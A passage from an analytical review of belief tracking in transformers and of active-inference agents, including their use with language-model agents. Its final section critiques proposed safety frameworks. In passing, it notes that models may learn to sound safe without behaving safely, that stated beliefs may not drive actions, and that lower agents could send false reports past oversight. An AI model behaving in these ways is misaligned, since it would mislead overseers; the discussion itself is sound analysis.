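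Mess3 has a weakness as a test, however, because its beliefs and next-letter probabilities carry the same information. The probability that the next letter is A, for example, equals 0.114 + 0.659 times the belief in state A. Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. For an observer who knows that the first bit has just appeared, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the first still affects the observer's beliefs because it helps determine the third. Distances between the beliefs decoded from this network matched distances between the ideal beliefs with an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

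This network held more information than its next prediction needed, but the information could be read only from all the layers together. A transformer built by hand predicts the same process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So although training tends to produce linear representations, failing to find one would not prove that a network lacks beliefs.

The fit is evidence about what the activations represent, and the paper says that it did not directly test whether the network performs Bayesian updating. A transformer does not need to update its previous belief, because it can recompute the belief from the earlier tokens. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses this question by interpreting attention as moving information within the triangle of beliefs to build the required pattern.

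The equation for η′ gives the exact posterior directly, without gradually lowering a free energy F inside the network. The experiments support one part of the computation claim, that internal variables represent the posterior, but not another, that these variables change by descending F.

### From toy processes to language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same geometry in six openly available language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a prompt of 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, with no further training. They used 40 such processes and designed 30 of them for the study, so those 30 were probably absent from the models' training data. A model therefore had to infer both the kind of process and its current state from the prompt.

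Prediction improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. A linear read-out from the activations after letter 15,000 recovered the ideal beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. The researchers fitted the read-out on 1,000 positions and tested it on 4,000 others. Shuffled or random beliefs gave a very poor fit.

The researchers also altered the part of the activations that the read-out had identified. Writing a suitable belief into that part left the models' predictions about as accurate as before, but writing in an unrelated belief made them much less accurate. This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because it indicates that the models use the information researchers can read from their activations.

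However, the range of 0.83 to 0.99 describes favourable cases, because Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict nearly optimally. The models' outputs were also less impressive than their activations. The researchers compared the outputs with simple predictors that use only the last k letters. The outputs of Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model, were typically as accurate as a predictor with k between about 3 and 5. The smallest model did no better than a predictor with k = 1 on 10 of the 20 processes in two of the four families. This is partly because the activations contain information about the next letter that the final output loses. Even so, a model with outputs this accurate still predicts noticeably less well than the ideal observer.

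In ordinary text, unlike such prompts, each word depends on much more than one hidden state. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, created an intermediate case. A language model wrote ordinary-looking documents while software nudged its activations, at every token, in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction was the hidden state. The directions were assigned places on a ring, and each stayed active for about 20 tokens on average before one of its two neighbours replaced it. Jerpelea trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on about 102 million tokens of this text and calculated the ideal beliefs from full knowledge of how the text was generated.

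| Training text | R² of the read-out | Hidden state identified |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state moves to a neighbour on the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Hidden state jumps to any other state | 0.41 | 52% |
| Ideal observer | – | 76.2% |

The second row is a control network, trained on the same eight states but without the ring. It still reached 0.41 on the ring-based documents, so most of the first network's fit comes from recognising traces of each state in recent words. Only the difference of 0.08 can reflect knowledge of which state is likely to follow which. Jerpelea checked this by comparing the two networks on text before the first change of state, where the ring is of no use, and they performed alike. The result supports belief tracking in realistic text, but only a small part of the fit distinguishes it from plain recognition.

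### Do language models update as Bayesians do?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the updating through predictions alone. They used the martingale property, which Bayesian predictions have when the order of the observations doesn't matter. It requires the current probability of an outcome to equal the average of the probabilities that the predictor would give after one more observation.

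If someone starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and sees three heads in four tosses, their probability of heads on the next toss is 4/6, or 0.667. It would rise to 5/7 after another head and fall to 4/7 after a tail. The average of these two values, weighted by 0.667 and 0.333, is again 0.667. For a predictor that moved to 0.80 after a head but was otherwise the same, the average would be 0.724, so its expected probability after the next toss would be higher than its current one.

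Falck and his co-authors derived statistical checks from this property and applied them to language models in three experiments. They found violations, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. They concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian.

That need not contradict Balcells and colleagues, because the two studies test different things. In Mess3 the order of the letters matters. After AA, the ideal observer gives A a probability of 0.756 for the next letter and 0.692 for the one after that, because the hidden state may change in the meantime. Even a perfect Bayesian would therefore fail the martingale test on this process. A language model might fail it on coin tosses because it treats them as a process that drifts, which is a sensible expectation for most text but wrong for coins. Its updating could then be Bayesian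 under a bad generative model. But almost any failure could be defended this way unless researchers identify the drifting model in advance.

Jerpelea, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) found that a language model that reads numbers drawn from a bell curve tracks their mean and variance, and adapts when these change. Together with the results on hidden Markov models, this suggests that language models hold approximately correct beliefs about simple processes but don't follow Bayes' rule closely enough to pass strict tests of consistency.

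### How far does this carry over?

Direct evidence now supports extending the findings from toy networks to large pretrained ones, but only for simple processes that researchers wrote into the prompt. There is no such evidence for the hidden causes of natural text, such as a writer's topic or intention, because nobody can write down the correct posterior over those causes to compare with a read-out.

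The size of a full posterior is a further obstacle, as Shai and colleagues point out. For 20 yes-or-no facts about a text, it needs a probability for each of 1,048,576 combinations, but the activations of Qwen3.5-9B have only 4,096 numbers per token. Any belief about a realistic set of causes must therefore be compressed.

According to Jerpelea, Shai and colleagues found in 2026 that transformers trained on several hidden processes at once represent a separate belief about each, in nearly independent parts of the activations. Beliefs about 20 yes-or-no facts would then take only 20 numbers. This form of compression would bring the work closer to variational inference, which often makes the same simplification by treating hidden variables as independent.

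Separate records are less accurate than a joint one when the facts are linked. Suppose that a story is probably either a comedy set in Paris or a tragedy set in Rome, with a posterior probability of 0.45 for each, and 0.05 for each of the other two combinations. Separate records would put comedy at 0.5 and Paris at 0.5, which gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. The KL divergence of that belief from the exact posterior is 0.51 nats. Training a transformer on two linked processes would show whether it represents the exact posterior or the approximation given by separate records. If it kept separate records, its beliefs would be approximate in the way that variational inference allows, but showing that it had reached them by lowering F would take a further experiment.

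## How do active-inference agents choose actions, and how well do they perform?

Experiments are needed to tell whether a transformer lowers a free energy as it runs, but an engineer can write an agent to do so. The computation claim is then true of that agent by design, at least for perception. To choose actions, the agent needs a second quantity, the expected free energy of a plan, written G. Researchers disagree about whether G follows from the free-energy principle, and the evidence that it improves an agent's performance is mixed.

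### The standard agent

The usual agent lives in a world with a finite number of hidden states, observations and actions. Its generative model consists of four tables, known by the letters A to D:

- A, the likelihood table, gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state.
- B, the transition table, gives the probability of each next state, depending on the present state and the action.
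- C, the preference table, gives each observation a probability, which is higher for the observations the agent seeks.
- D, the initial-state table, gives the agent's beliefs at the start.

Suppose an agent stands in front of a jar that contains either sugar or salt, with probability 0.5 each (table D). It can eat a biscuit from a plate, or it can turn the jar round and read the label. The label always matches the contents, and the biscuit tastes the same whatever is in the jar (table A). Neither action changes the contents (table B). The agent's preference is 0.4 for the taste of the biscuit and 0.3 for each of the two labels (table C).

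At every step the agent first updates its beliefs. It uses B to predict the present state, then A to correct the prediction in light of the new observation, as the farmer did with the crop. In larger models it approximates the result by lowering F. It then scores each plan, meaning each sequence of actions. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, give the score for a single future step as

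G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[KL( q(s|o) ‖ q(s|π) )]

where π is the plan, p̃(o) is the preference table and E averages over the observations the agent expects under the plan. The first term is the surprise of those observations under the preferences. The second is the expected information gain, or how far the observation will move the agent's beliefs on average. For a longer plan, the agent adds up the scores of the steps.

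Eating the biscuit has a surprise of −ln 0.4 = 0.916 and teaches the agent nothing, so its G is 0.916. Either label has a surprise of −ln 0.3 = 1.204, but by reading it the agent learns which of two equally likely answers is true, a gain of ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The G of reading the label is therefore 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511.

The agent then chooses a plan at random, with probability proportional to exp(−G), a rule called softmax. Here exp(−0.916) is 0.4 and exp(−0.511) is 0.6, so the agent reads the label with probability 0.6. Without the information term, it would eat the biscuit with probability 0.571. Once it has read the label, a second reading would teach it nothing, so it becomes more likely to eat the biscuit than to read the label again.

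The next table shows what happens when the label is less reliable. The biscuit's G stays at 0.916 throughout.

| Label matches the contents | Surprise under preferences | Expected information gain | G | Probability of reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 | 0.600 |
| 90% of the time | 1.204 | 0.368 | 0.836 | 0.520 |
| Half the time (pure chance) | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 | 0.429 |

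G distinguishes the accurate label from the random one because it counts only what an observation reveals about hidden states. An agent that sought only unpredictable observations would value both labels equally.

In *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, Patrick Kenny quotes a fuller version of the choice rule from the standard textbook. This version adds to G a prior over plans, which can represent habits, and the free energy of past observations under each plan.

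The agent learns by keeping a running count for each entry in a table and dividing by the totals to get probabilities. Since it can't see the hidden state, it splits each new observation among the states in proportion to its beliefs. Suppose the farmer has counts of 9 heavy crops and 1 light crop on rich soil, and 2 heavy and 8 light on poor soil. A heavy crop arrives, and he believes with probability 0.818 that the soil is rich. He adds 0.818 to the heavy-crop count for rich soil and 0.182 to the heavy-crop count for poor soil. This raises the estimated chance of a heavy crop from 0.9 to 0.908 on rich soil and from 0.2 to 0.214 on poor soil.

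Scoring every plan soon becomes impractical, since four actions over ten steps give 1,048,576 plans. A plan is also a fixed sequence, so it can't react to what happens on the way. For example, no single plan can express "read the label, then put the contents in the tea only if they are sugar". *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) therefore distinguishes a plan from a policy, which specifies an action for each state the agent may be in. (Much of the active-inference literature uses "policy" for what this paper calls a plan.) Other researchers have used tree search, in which the agent works out what it would believe after each possible observation and how it would then act.

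### Does G follow from the principle?

The usual argument for expected free energy (G) is by contradiction. An agent must have some prior belief about what it will do. If everything about the agent changes so as to lower free energy, the only consistent belief is that it will choose plans that lower free energy in future. It doesn't yet know its future observations, so it has to use the expected value of free energy. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) presents planning this way, as the result of a prior that favours paths with low G.

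Millidge and colleagues accept the outline of this argument but deny that it leads to G. They keep the definition of F, apply it to a future time and average over the observations that the agent expects. The result, which they call the free energy of the future (FEF), differs from G in one place:

FEF(π) = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p̃(o,s)]

G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o,s)]

Here p̃(o,s) is the generative model with the preferences built in. FEF contains the belief that the agent will hold after the observation, as F does, whereas G contains the belief it holds beforehand. The two expressions differ by exactly the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that G includes a drive to explore because it was defined that way. FEF is also an upper bound on expected surprise, as F is on surprise. When the agent's inference is accurate, G lies below expected surprise, so making G smaller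 can move it further from the quantity that organisms supposedly keep low.

They add that an agent using FEF would explore as little as possible. That depends on where the preferences enter the model. If the preferences are a distribution over observations, as in the jar example, FEF equals the expected surprise, which is 1.204 for both the accurate label and the random one, so the agent would be indifferent to information. It would avoid information only if one wrote the preferences into the likelihood and held the likelihood fixed instead. The agent has no reason to explore in either case, so their main conclusion stands.

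Their proposed replacement is the free energy of the expected future (FEEF), the KL divergence of the agent's predictions from its preferences, over states and observations jointly. It becomes the ordinary F once an observation has arrived, so one objective covers both perception and planning. FEEF contains the same information term as G, but also a term that favours observations the agent cannot predict even when it knows the hidden state. The jar example shows the effect this term can have.

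| Action | FEF | G | FEEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the biscuit | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Read an accurate label | 1.204 | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Read a random label | 1.204 | 1.204 | 0.511 |

An agent that minimised FEEF would read a meaningless label as readily as an accurate one. FEEF, the replacement for G, has a clearer derivation but leads to worse behaviour in this case.

Kenny treats future states and observations as hidden variables, just like past states, and doesn't use G. He looks for the distribution q over all of them that has the smallest KL divergence from the agent's model. Under q, past observations must be the ones the agent made, and future observations must follow from future states according to table A. This divergence is the variational free energy for the past, and for the future it reduces to the divergence of the predicted states from those the model makes probable.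 The same standard algorithm handles both, and every update is guaranteed to lower the divergence. G has no such guarantee because it can't be written as a KL divergence.

Kenny also finds a flaw in the usual derivation of G. It relies on two approximations, one of which assumes that future observations won't change the agent's beliefs about future states. Together, they make states and observations independent, so neither carries any information about the other, but that information is the term the derivation is supposed to produce. Without either approximation, the expected free energy differs from his divergence only by the entropy of the predicted observations, and it isn't the version that most of the literature uses. He leaves it to experiments to determine whether the extra entropy term would help an agent.

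Nuijten and colleagues go the other way and recover the usual G from F. They leave the objective alone and change the model, multiplying it by the preferences and by some additional factors that they call epistemic priors. One factor makes a plan more probable if it could lead to many different states. Another makes a state more probable if the observations in it are predictable, and a third does the same for observations that would teach the agent about its model's unknown parameters. When they minimise F for the enlarged model, the best distribution over plans is

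q(π) ∝ exp( −G(π) − C(π) − P(π) )

C is a complexity term, which increases the more the agent's predictions under the plan depart from its original model, and P is the negative log of the plan's prior probability. The softmax rule now follows from minimising F, and one algorithm can handle both perception and planning.

This is useful to engineers, but I don't think it settles where G comes from. The epistemic priors contain q, the belief the agent is still working out, so they change as it plans, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before inference begins. Nuijten and colleagues also chose the epistemic priors so that G would result. De Vries, one of the three, argues in a 2026 paper for engineers, *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, that choosing plans by G introduces no new principle because it follows from standard inference "under the modeling commitments described above". The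 desire for information is one of those commitments. One can turn almost any objective into a free energy by adding the right factors to the model, as with the thermostat whose loss became a prior.

F can also reward behaviour a designer doesn't want, such as acting at random. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), which extends the epistemic priors to agents that must learn their own tables, adds a correction for policies to remove this reward.

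De Vries describes another derivation of G, which starts from physics. If an agent consists of many smaller agents, their fast fluctuations may average out, so the whole responds almost deterministically to what it senses. Its remaining uncertainty then concerns only the outside world, and proponents derive information-seeking from that. This derivation needs an assumption about the agent that isn't part of the free-energy principle, so G doesn't follow from the principle alone, although one can still defend it as a sensible design. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* justifies G as a combination of Bayesian decision theory, for choosing good outcomes, and optimal experimental design, for choosing informative observations.

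### Control as inference and reinforcement learning

Researchers treated planning as inference before active inference adopted the idea. In control as inference, the designer turns rewards into probabilities by exponentiating them, assumes the agent will succeed, and asks which actions would best explain that success. The method is closely related to the Bayesian account of tuning language models, which also assumes an "optimal" outcome.

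Nuijten and colleagues describe a known fault of this method: it produces optimistic agents. Because the agent assumes it will succeed, it overestimates the probability of lucky events, including those it can't influence. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected reward is only 0.6. But the exponential of its reward averages 4.82, compared with 2.72 for the safe action, so an agent that assumes success prefers to gamble. It also believes it would win 83 per cent of the time.

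| Score for each action | Safe action | Gamble | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the average exponentiated reward (control as inference) | 1 | 1.572 | 0.639 |
| Expected reward | 1 | 0.6 | 0.401 |
| −G, up to a constant | 1 | 1.100 | 0.525 |

G avoids this kind of optimism because it averages over what the agent actually expects to happen, but it has a different bias. If the result of the gamble counts as a hidden state, seeing the result brings 0.5 nats of information, enough to make the gamble slightly more attractive than the safe action. G rewards the agent for resolving uncertainty that the agent created by gambling, even if the information has no further use.

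The preferences are rewards in another notation, since almost any loss can be rewritten as a surprise. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) identifies this rewriting as the foundation of active inference. In the jar example, a preference of 0.4 instead of 0.3 is the same as an extra reward of 0.288. A reinforcement-learning engineer could therefore build an identical agent by giving the biscuit that extra reward and adding a bonus equal to the expected information gain.

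The designer chooses how sharply peaked the agent's preferences are, which has much the same effect as choosing a weight for the bonus. If the preference for the biscuit is 0.8 and the preference for each label is 0.1, the agent reads the label with probability 0.2 instead of 0.6, although the label is just as informative as before. Proponents see an advantage in having the bonus built in, because the designer doesn't have to set its weight directly.

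A reinforcement-learning agent can also value information without any bonus, if it plans over its own beliefs. Suppose the agent will later make tea. Adding sugar earns a reward of 1, adding salt earns -1 and leaving the tea alone earns 0. Without reading the label, the best it can expect is 0. If it reads the label first, it can add the contents only when they are sugar, so it expects 0.5. Reading is then worth 0.5, only because of what the agent can do afterwards. If the jar's contents never affected its reward, this agent wouldn't give up anything to read the label, whereas the active-inference agent would still choose the label over the biscuit 60 per cent of the time. Which agent is better depends on whether the designer has foreseen every use of the information. Exact planning over beliefs also usually takes too much computation, so a general preference for information can be a reasonable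 substitute.

De Vries argues for active inference mainly on engineering grounds. He concedes that reinforcement learning can represent uncertainty and support exploration, but says that engineers often add these abilities as separate parts. A typical robot has one program for vision, another for planning and a third for motor control, each with its own objective, and the connections between them tend to break. In his design, the whole agent is a single probabilistic model drawn as a graph. Each node repeatedly sends short messages to its neighbours, and these local calculations together lower F. The agent can act at any moment on the beliefs it has reached so far. If a camera fails, the beliefs that depended on it drift back towards their priors while the rest of the graph keeps working. A robot footballer whose view of the ball is blocked would move to see better before deciding whether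 to pass.

These are plausible advantages for machines with limited power and strict deadlines. They come mostly from the message passing and the single model, so a similar design with a different planning objective might share many of them. De Vries also claims that active inference makes reward design easier, since F is the same for every task and the preferences belong to the model. But someone still has to supply the preferences, or a way of learning them, and an agent with badly chosen preferences would go wrong just as one with a bad reward function would. He states that the paper offers no benchmark comparisons, and his football team example is a sketch.

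### From hand-written tables to games

A table can't list every possible camera image, so between 2018 and 2021 several groups replaced the tables with neural networks, an approach known as deep active inference. One network inferred hidden states from images, others predicted the next state and the next image, and the agent used these predictions to estimate G. Researchers applied such agents to standard reinforcement-learning tasks. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, who work in this area, write in *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) that in practice these efforts largely rediscovered familiar exploration bonuses, and that active inference "has not delivered major practical gains in state-of-the-art RL".

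*AXIOM* (2025), from the company VERSES and university researchers in Britain and Germany, took a different approach and used no neural networks. The agent, also called AXIOM, assumes that the world consists of objects and learns about them with four linked models:

1. The first groups the pixels of each frame into objects, each with a position, a colour and a size.
2. The second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape.
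3. The third describes motion as a set of simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing, which all objects share.
4. The fourth predicts which pattern an object will follow next and what reward will result, given the agent's action and the nearest other object.

AXIOM updates its beliefs after every frame by lowering F. If nothing in a model explains a new observation well enough, AXIOM adds a component, such as a new type of object. Every 500 frames it tries merging components of the fourth model. Merging lets it generalise from a few missed balls to the rule that a ball hitting the bottom of the screen costs points. To act, it predicts the results of many plans and chooses the one with the lowest G. In AXIOM, the information term of G measures how much the agent would learn about the fourth model.

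The developers tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten simple video games they had created for the purpose with a language model's help. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn a game, and the developers repeated every run with ten random seeds. They compared AXIOM with two strong reinforcement-learning systems that learn from pixels: BBF, which learns the value of actions without predicting what will happen next, and DreamerV3, which learns a world model. The table gives the total reward over the 10,000 steps, with the standard deviation across seeds.

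| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without the information term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 | −71 ± 16 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 | 8 ± 19 |
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 | −7 ± 3 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 | −32 ± 2 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 | 190 ± 16 |
| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 | 200 ± 20 |
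| Gold | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 | 207 ± 17 |
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 | 216 ± 11 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 | 181 ± 72 |
| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 | −43 ± 26 |

AXIOM had the highest mean score of the three systems in six games, by a wide margin in Gold and Hunt. According to the paper, it did at least as well as both rivals in every game, but its mean score was lower than both of theirs in Cross and Drive.

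The last column matters most for active inference, because without the information term AXIOM only plans for expected reward with a learned model. Removing the term raised the average score in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the spread between seeds. The developers explain that the term sped up learning in some games, such as Bounce, but in others led the agent into situations that were informative but reduced its reward. Preventing AXIOM from merging components had a much larger effect in some games, reducing its score from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. AXIOM's advantage over BBF and DreamerV3 therefore seems to come from its assumptions about objects and its fast Bayesian learning, with little contribution from G.

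The games also match AXIOM's built-in assumptions almost exactly, since they contain single-coloured shapes that move along smooth paths and rarely interact. BBF and DreamerV3 start without these assumptions, and the developers of AXIOM ran both largely with their published settings. The developers confirmed that the two systems do improve with more than 10,000 steps in the games where they had seemed to learn nothing. They acknowledge that they built AXIOM's assumptions in by hand, and leave more complex games such as those of Atari and Minecraft to future work. All of these results are the developers' own, but they have released the code and the games, so others can repeat the comparison.

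AXIOM has between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It updates its model in 18 milliseconds per step on one graphics processor, whereas BBF takes 135. But unlike BBF, AXIOM also plans, which adds between 252 and 534 milliseconds per step. At these rates, 10,000 steps would take AXIOM between 45 and 92 minutes, BBF about 23 minutes and DreamerV3 nearly three hours.

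Some of the 2026 work uses tasks that active-inference researchers did not design. Nuijten and colleagues tested their method on DoorKey-8x8, a task from the public MiniGrid collection in which an agent with a limited view has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They report that it works there, whereas existing table-based active-inference methods can't operate in an environment of that size. In a smaller maze where actions sometimes had unintended results, policies did better than fixed plans. They also found that the epistemic priors were enough to make an agent seek information. These results are advances on earlier active inference, but DoorKey is a small grid world, and running on it is a modest standard compared with what reinforcement learning has achieved.

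Akgül and colleagues report substantial gains on a broad set of tabular and continuous-control tasks. Their method builds on distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the probability of each total reward an action might lead to, instead of just the average. The method groups similar situations together in a learned representation and applies distributional learning to that representation, so the agent never needs an explicit model of how the world changes.

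It is less clear what active inference contributes to those gains. Akgül and colleagues rederive its objective and argue that, once the designer fixes the distribution of desired observations, most of the usual machinery becomes unnecessary. The three remaining terms train the agent to predict the next observation, favour preferred observations and keep the agent's actions varied. They point out that this amounts to a familiar kind of model-based reinforcement learning. The reduced objective has no term for information gain, the part of G that was supposed to set active inference apart.

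Agents that do calculate G still have too many plans to score. *JAXbounce* (2026) introduces a Pong-like game as a benchmark for active inference in continuous control, beyond the field's usual low-dimensional tasks. The paper leaves better ways of sampling plans and amortisation to future work. Amortisation means training a network to produce in one pass what the agent would otherwise recompute at every step.

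## What does active inference add to language-model agents, and does it make them safer?

An agent that scores plans by expected free energy, G, needs a model of its world and a short list of plans worth scoring. A language model could help with both, because it contains a lot of knowledge and can suggest a few sensible next steps. Two recent designs use a small active-inference layer to direct a language model.

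Prakki (2024), in *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems*, built a layer that chooses prompts and web searches for a research assistant. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, treat asking the user a question, searching or trying a prompt as an experiment that must be worth the tokens it uses. Their three studies used a game of Twenty Questions, a writing task with clarifying questions, and a search for the best of several prompts.

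| | Prakki's assistant | Twenty Questions | Clarifying questions | Choice of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Current prompt (33 options), search (11) and level of information (3) | The target item | The tone, length and format the user wants | Which of six prompts is most accurate |
| Observations | Six quality scores and the level of information | The target's value on one attribute | The user's answer | Whether one exam answer was right |
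| Actions | Use a prompt, run a search or do nothing | Ask about an attribute | Ask about tone, length or format, or start writing | Try a prompt on one exam question |
| How the agent chooses | G, over two steps | The language model's own judgement | Uncertainty per token, with weights set by hand | Several rules, including information gain and a score called expected free energy |

The language model processes and generates text as usual in all four cases. Any claim that such a system computes a free energy is about the added layer, not the language model's activations.

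### A layer that chooses prompts and searches

Prakki's layer starts with tables in which every quality score is equally likely. After each action, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, grades the result from 0 to 10. It grades the assistant's answers for accuracy, relevance and comprehensiveness, and search results for relevance, usefulness and the quality of the source. The layer uses these grades, but not the content of the search results, to update its tables. It then scores plans by G, including what it would learn about the tables, and takes the first step of the best plan.

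Prakki set the preferences by hand, at −32 for no information, 8 for basic information and 64 for detailed information. Converted to probabilities, these values make "basic" 56 nats more surprising than "detailed", whereas complete certainty about the hidden state is worth at most about 7 nats. However strong this preference is, it cannot favour searching or any other plan. According to the layer's transition table, the level of information changes in the same way whatever the agent does, so the preference adds the same amount to every plan.

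In the experiment, the agent mostly ran searches for about 40 steps and then mostly tried prompts. Prakki interprets this as a shift from exploring to exploiting that arises naturally from minimising free energy. A rule that tried every option a few times and then repeated the best would also make this shift. The paper doesn't compare the agent with any simpler rule, with a version that lacks the information term, or with the assistant on its own.

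Prakki's other evidence is that the tables started uniform and developed a clear structure. But the learning rate makes this almost inevitable, and the tables would look just as structured if the grades were mostly noise. Each grade adds 50 to a count that starts at 1, so if the agent is certain which prompt it used, a single 8 raises the estimated probability of an 8 from 0.09 to 0.84.

### Is a question worth its tokens?

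Dutta and colleagues score each question by its expected free energy, G. When no reply is preferable to any other, the surprise term is the same for every question, and they prove that the question with the lowest G then has the highest expected information gain. In their Twenty Questions game, a plain information-gain rule would therefore pick the same questions and do just as well.

The target in this game is one of up to 300 items in a table, and every answer is a truthful entry from the table, so the value of a question depends only on how it divides the remaining items. With eight items left, a question that splits them four and four gives 0.693 nats of information, and one that separates one item from the other seven gives 0.377.

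The most informative first question isn't always the best one. Suppose that after an even split of eight items, the available questions can only separate one item at a time from either group of four. The game then takes 3.25 questions on average. Another first question might split the items three and five, which is less informative, but leave a group of five that can be divided into two and three. That game takes 3.125 questions on average. Dutta and colleagues calculate the exact best strategy by working backwards from small groups of items, and compare language models with it.

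Seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made steady progress but asked more questions than the best strategy required. The models chose the questions themselves, without a layer that calculated G, so the game measures how much they could improve but not whether active inference would produce that improvement. The prompts printed in the paper name the attributes but omit the table of items, which the best strategy relies on, so part of the gap may come from missing information rather than poor planning.

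The writing study did use a layer. GPT-4o had to describe a product without knowing whether the user wanted a formal or friendly tone, a short or medium length, and bullet points or a paragraph. The layer could first ask about any of these, and a program simulated truthful answers. Another program then checked the format, the length and the exact wording of three product features, but not the tone. The tuned layer passed on 9 of 24 test products (37.5 per cent) and used about 219 tokens per product. Without questions, the model passed on one (4.2 per cent) and used about 112 tokens per product.

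Instead of calculating G, the layer in this study divides its uncertainty about each property by the number of tokens the next question uses, which is 24 for the first question, 48 for the second and 72 for the third. It starts out equally uncertain about all three properties, so the ratio doesn't determine which to ask about first. The tuned version also multiplies the ratio by 1 for format, 0.6 for length and 0.25 for tone, in line with what the checking program rewards. Because the properties are independent, an answer about one never changes the score of another. The layer therefore asks the same questions in the same order for every product, and a short fixed script would get the same results.

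When uncertainty is measured in bits, the layer's settings lead it to ask about format and then length, the only two style properties that the program checks. Fifteen of the 24 descriptions still failed. Since GPT-4o had been told both properties, most of the remaining failures must have come from how it wrote.

Dutta and colleagues also state a rule that needs no such weights. The agent should ask only if it expects the answer to reduce the loss from its final decision by more than the penalty for asking. Decision theorists call this expected reduction the value of information. If GPT-4o wrote perfectly but had to guess the wanted format and length, it would get both right one time in four. Knowing the format would raise its chances to one in two, and knowing both would make success certain, but knowing the tone would change nothing. The reinforcement-learning agent in the jar example reasoned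 about the label in the same way.

Their prompt study compares information gain with a score that they call expected free energy. The agent had up to 400 science questions to find which of six system prompts made GPT-4o most accurate. The score blends the expected information about which prompt is best with the expected improvement in the best estimated accuracy, both per token. The weight on information falls from 1 to 0.1 over the trials. Dutta and colleagues found that this blend and information gain alone were often the most informative rules early on, while expected improvement alone settled on a few prompts too soon. They don't claim that the blend chose a better prompt than information gain. They also had to set the falling weight by hand, which G is supposed to make unnecessary.

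None of these results gives a reason to prefer G to a plain information-gain rule that accounts for costs. Dutta and colleagues present active inference as a design principle rather than a rival to reinforcement learning. It has some value as a principle because it makes an engineer write down what the agent believes, what each question could reveal and which outcomes matter. For example, the checking program ignored tone, so writing out the outcomes makes it obvious that asking about tone wastes tokens.

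### Beliefs in plain language

Four recent papers argue that active inference would make agents safer, which would be a much larger benefit than better questions, but none reports an experiment.

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes replacing the standard agent's numerical tables with sentences. A preference might be "avoid complicated solutions", and an entry in the transition table might describe in words what an action does. Wen argues that large numerical tables are as hard to interpret as a neural network's weights, whereas a supervisor could read and correct sentences. A language model would estimate F and G by reasoning in words. Each quantity can be written in two equivalent ways, so the model would reason through both until its conclusions agreed.

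The numerical tables have an advantage over the sentences because the agent calculates with them. Prakki's agent uses the preferences in its table to calculate G. A sentence in a prompt affects a language model's output, but so do the model's weights, and the model may act on something in the weights that contradicts the sentence. Suppose an agent deletes a folder that its notes list as backed up. A supervisor could change the note to list no backup and run the agent again. If the agent still deletes the folder, the stated belief did not drive the action. Balcells and colleagues ran the same kind of test on activations.

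Reasoning through two formulas wouldn't reveal this fault, because the same model writes both arguments and can make them agree without acting on either. Wen warns of this problem with Constitutional AI, a method that trains models to follow written principles, because such models may learn to sound safe without behaving safely. Wen argues that active inference offers stronger theoretical guarantees because it is based on variational principles. But those guarantees apply to algorithms that lower F, and a model can write a convincing paragraph about F without lowering it. Wen lists the transparency of language among the framework's open problems. One proposed measure, an "interpretability score", would record how human-like the agent's reasoning appears, but reasoning can appear human and still have little to do with the agent's action.

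The framework also arranges agents in a hierarchy, with human values at the top and a Markov blanket around each agent. Wen says that errors in a lower agent cannot spread beyond its blanket unless a higher agent approves. Any protection would have to come from the approval step, because influence passes through a Markov blanket and a false report from a lower agent would cross it like any other message.

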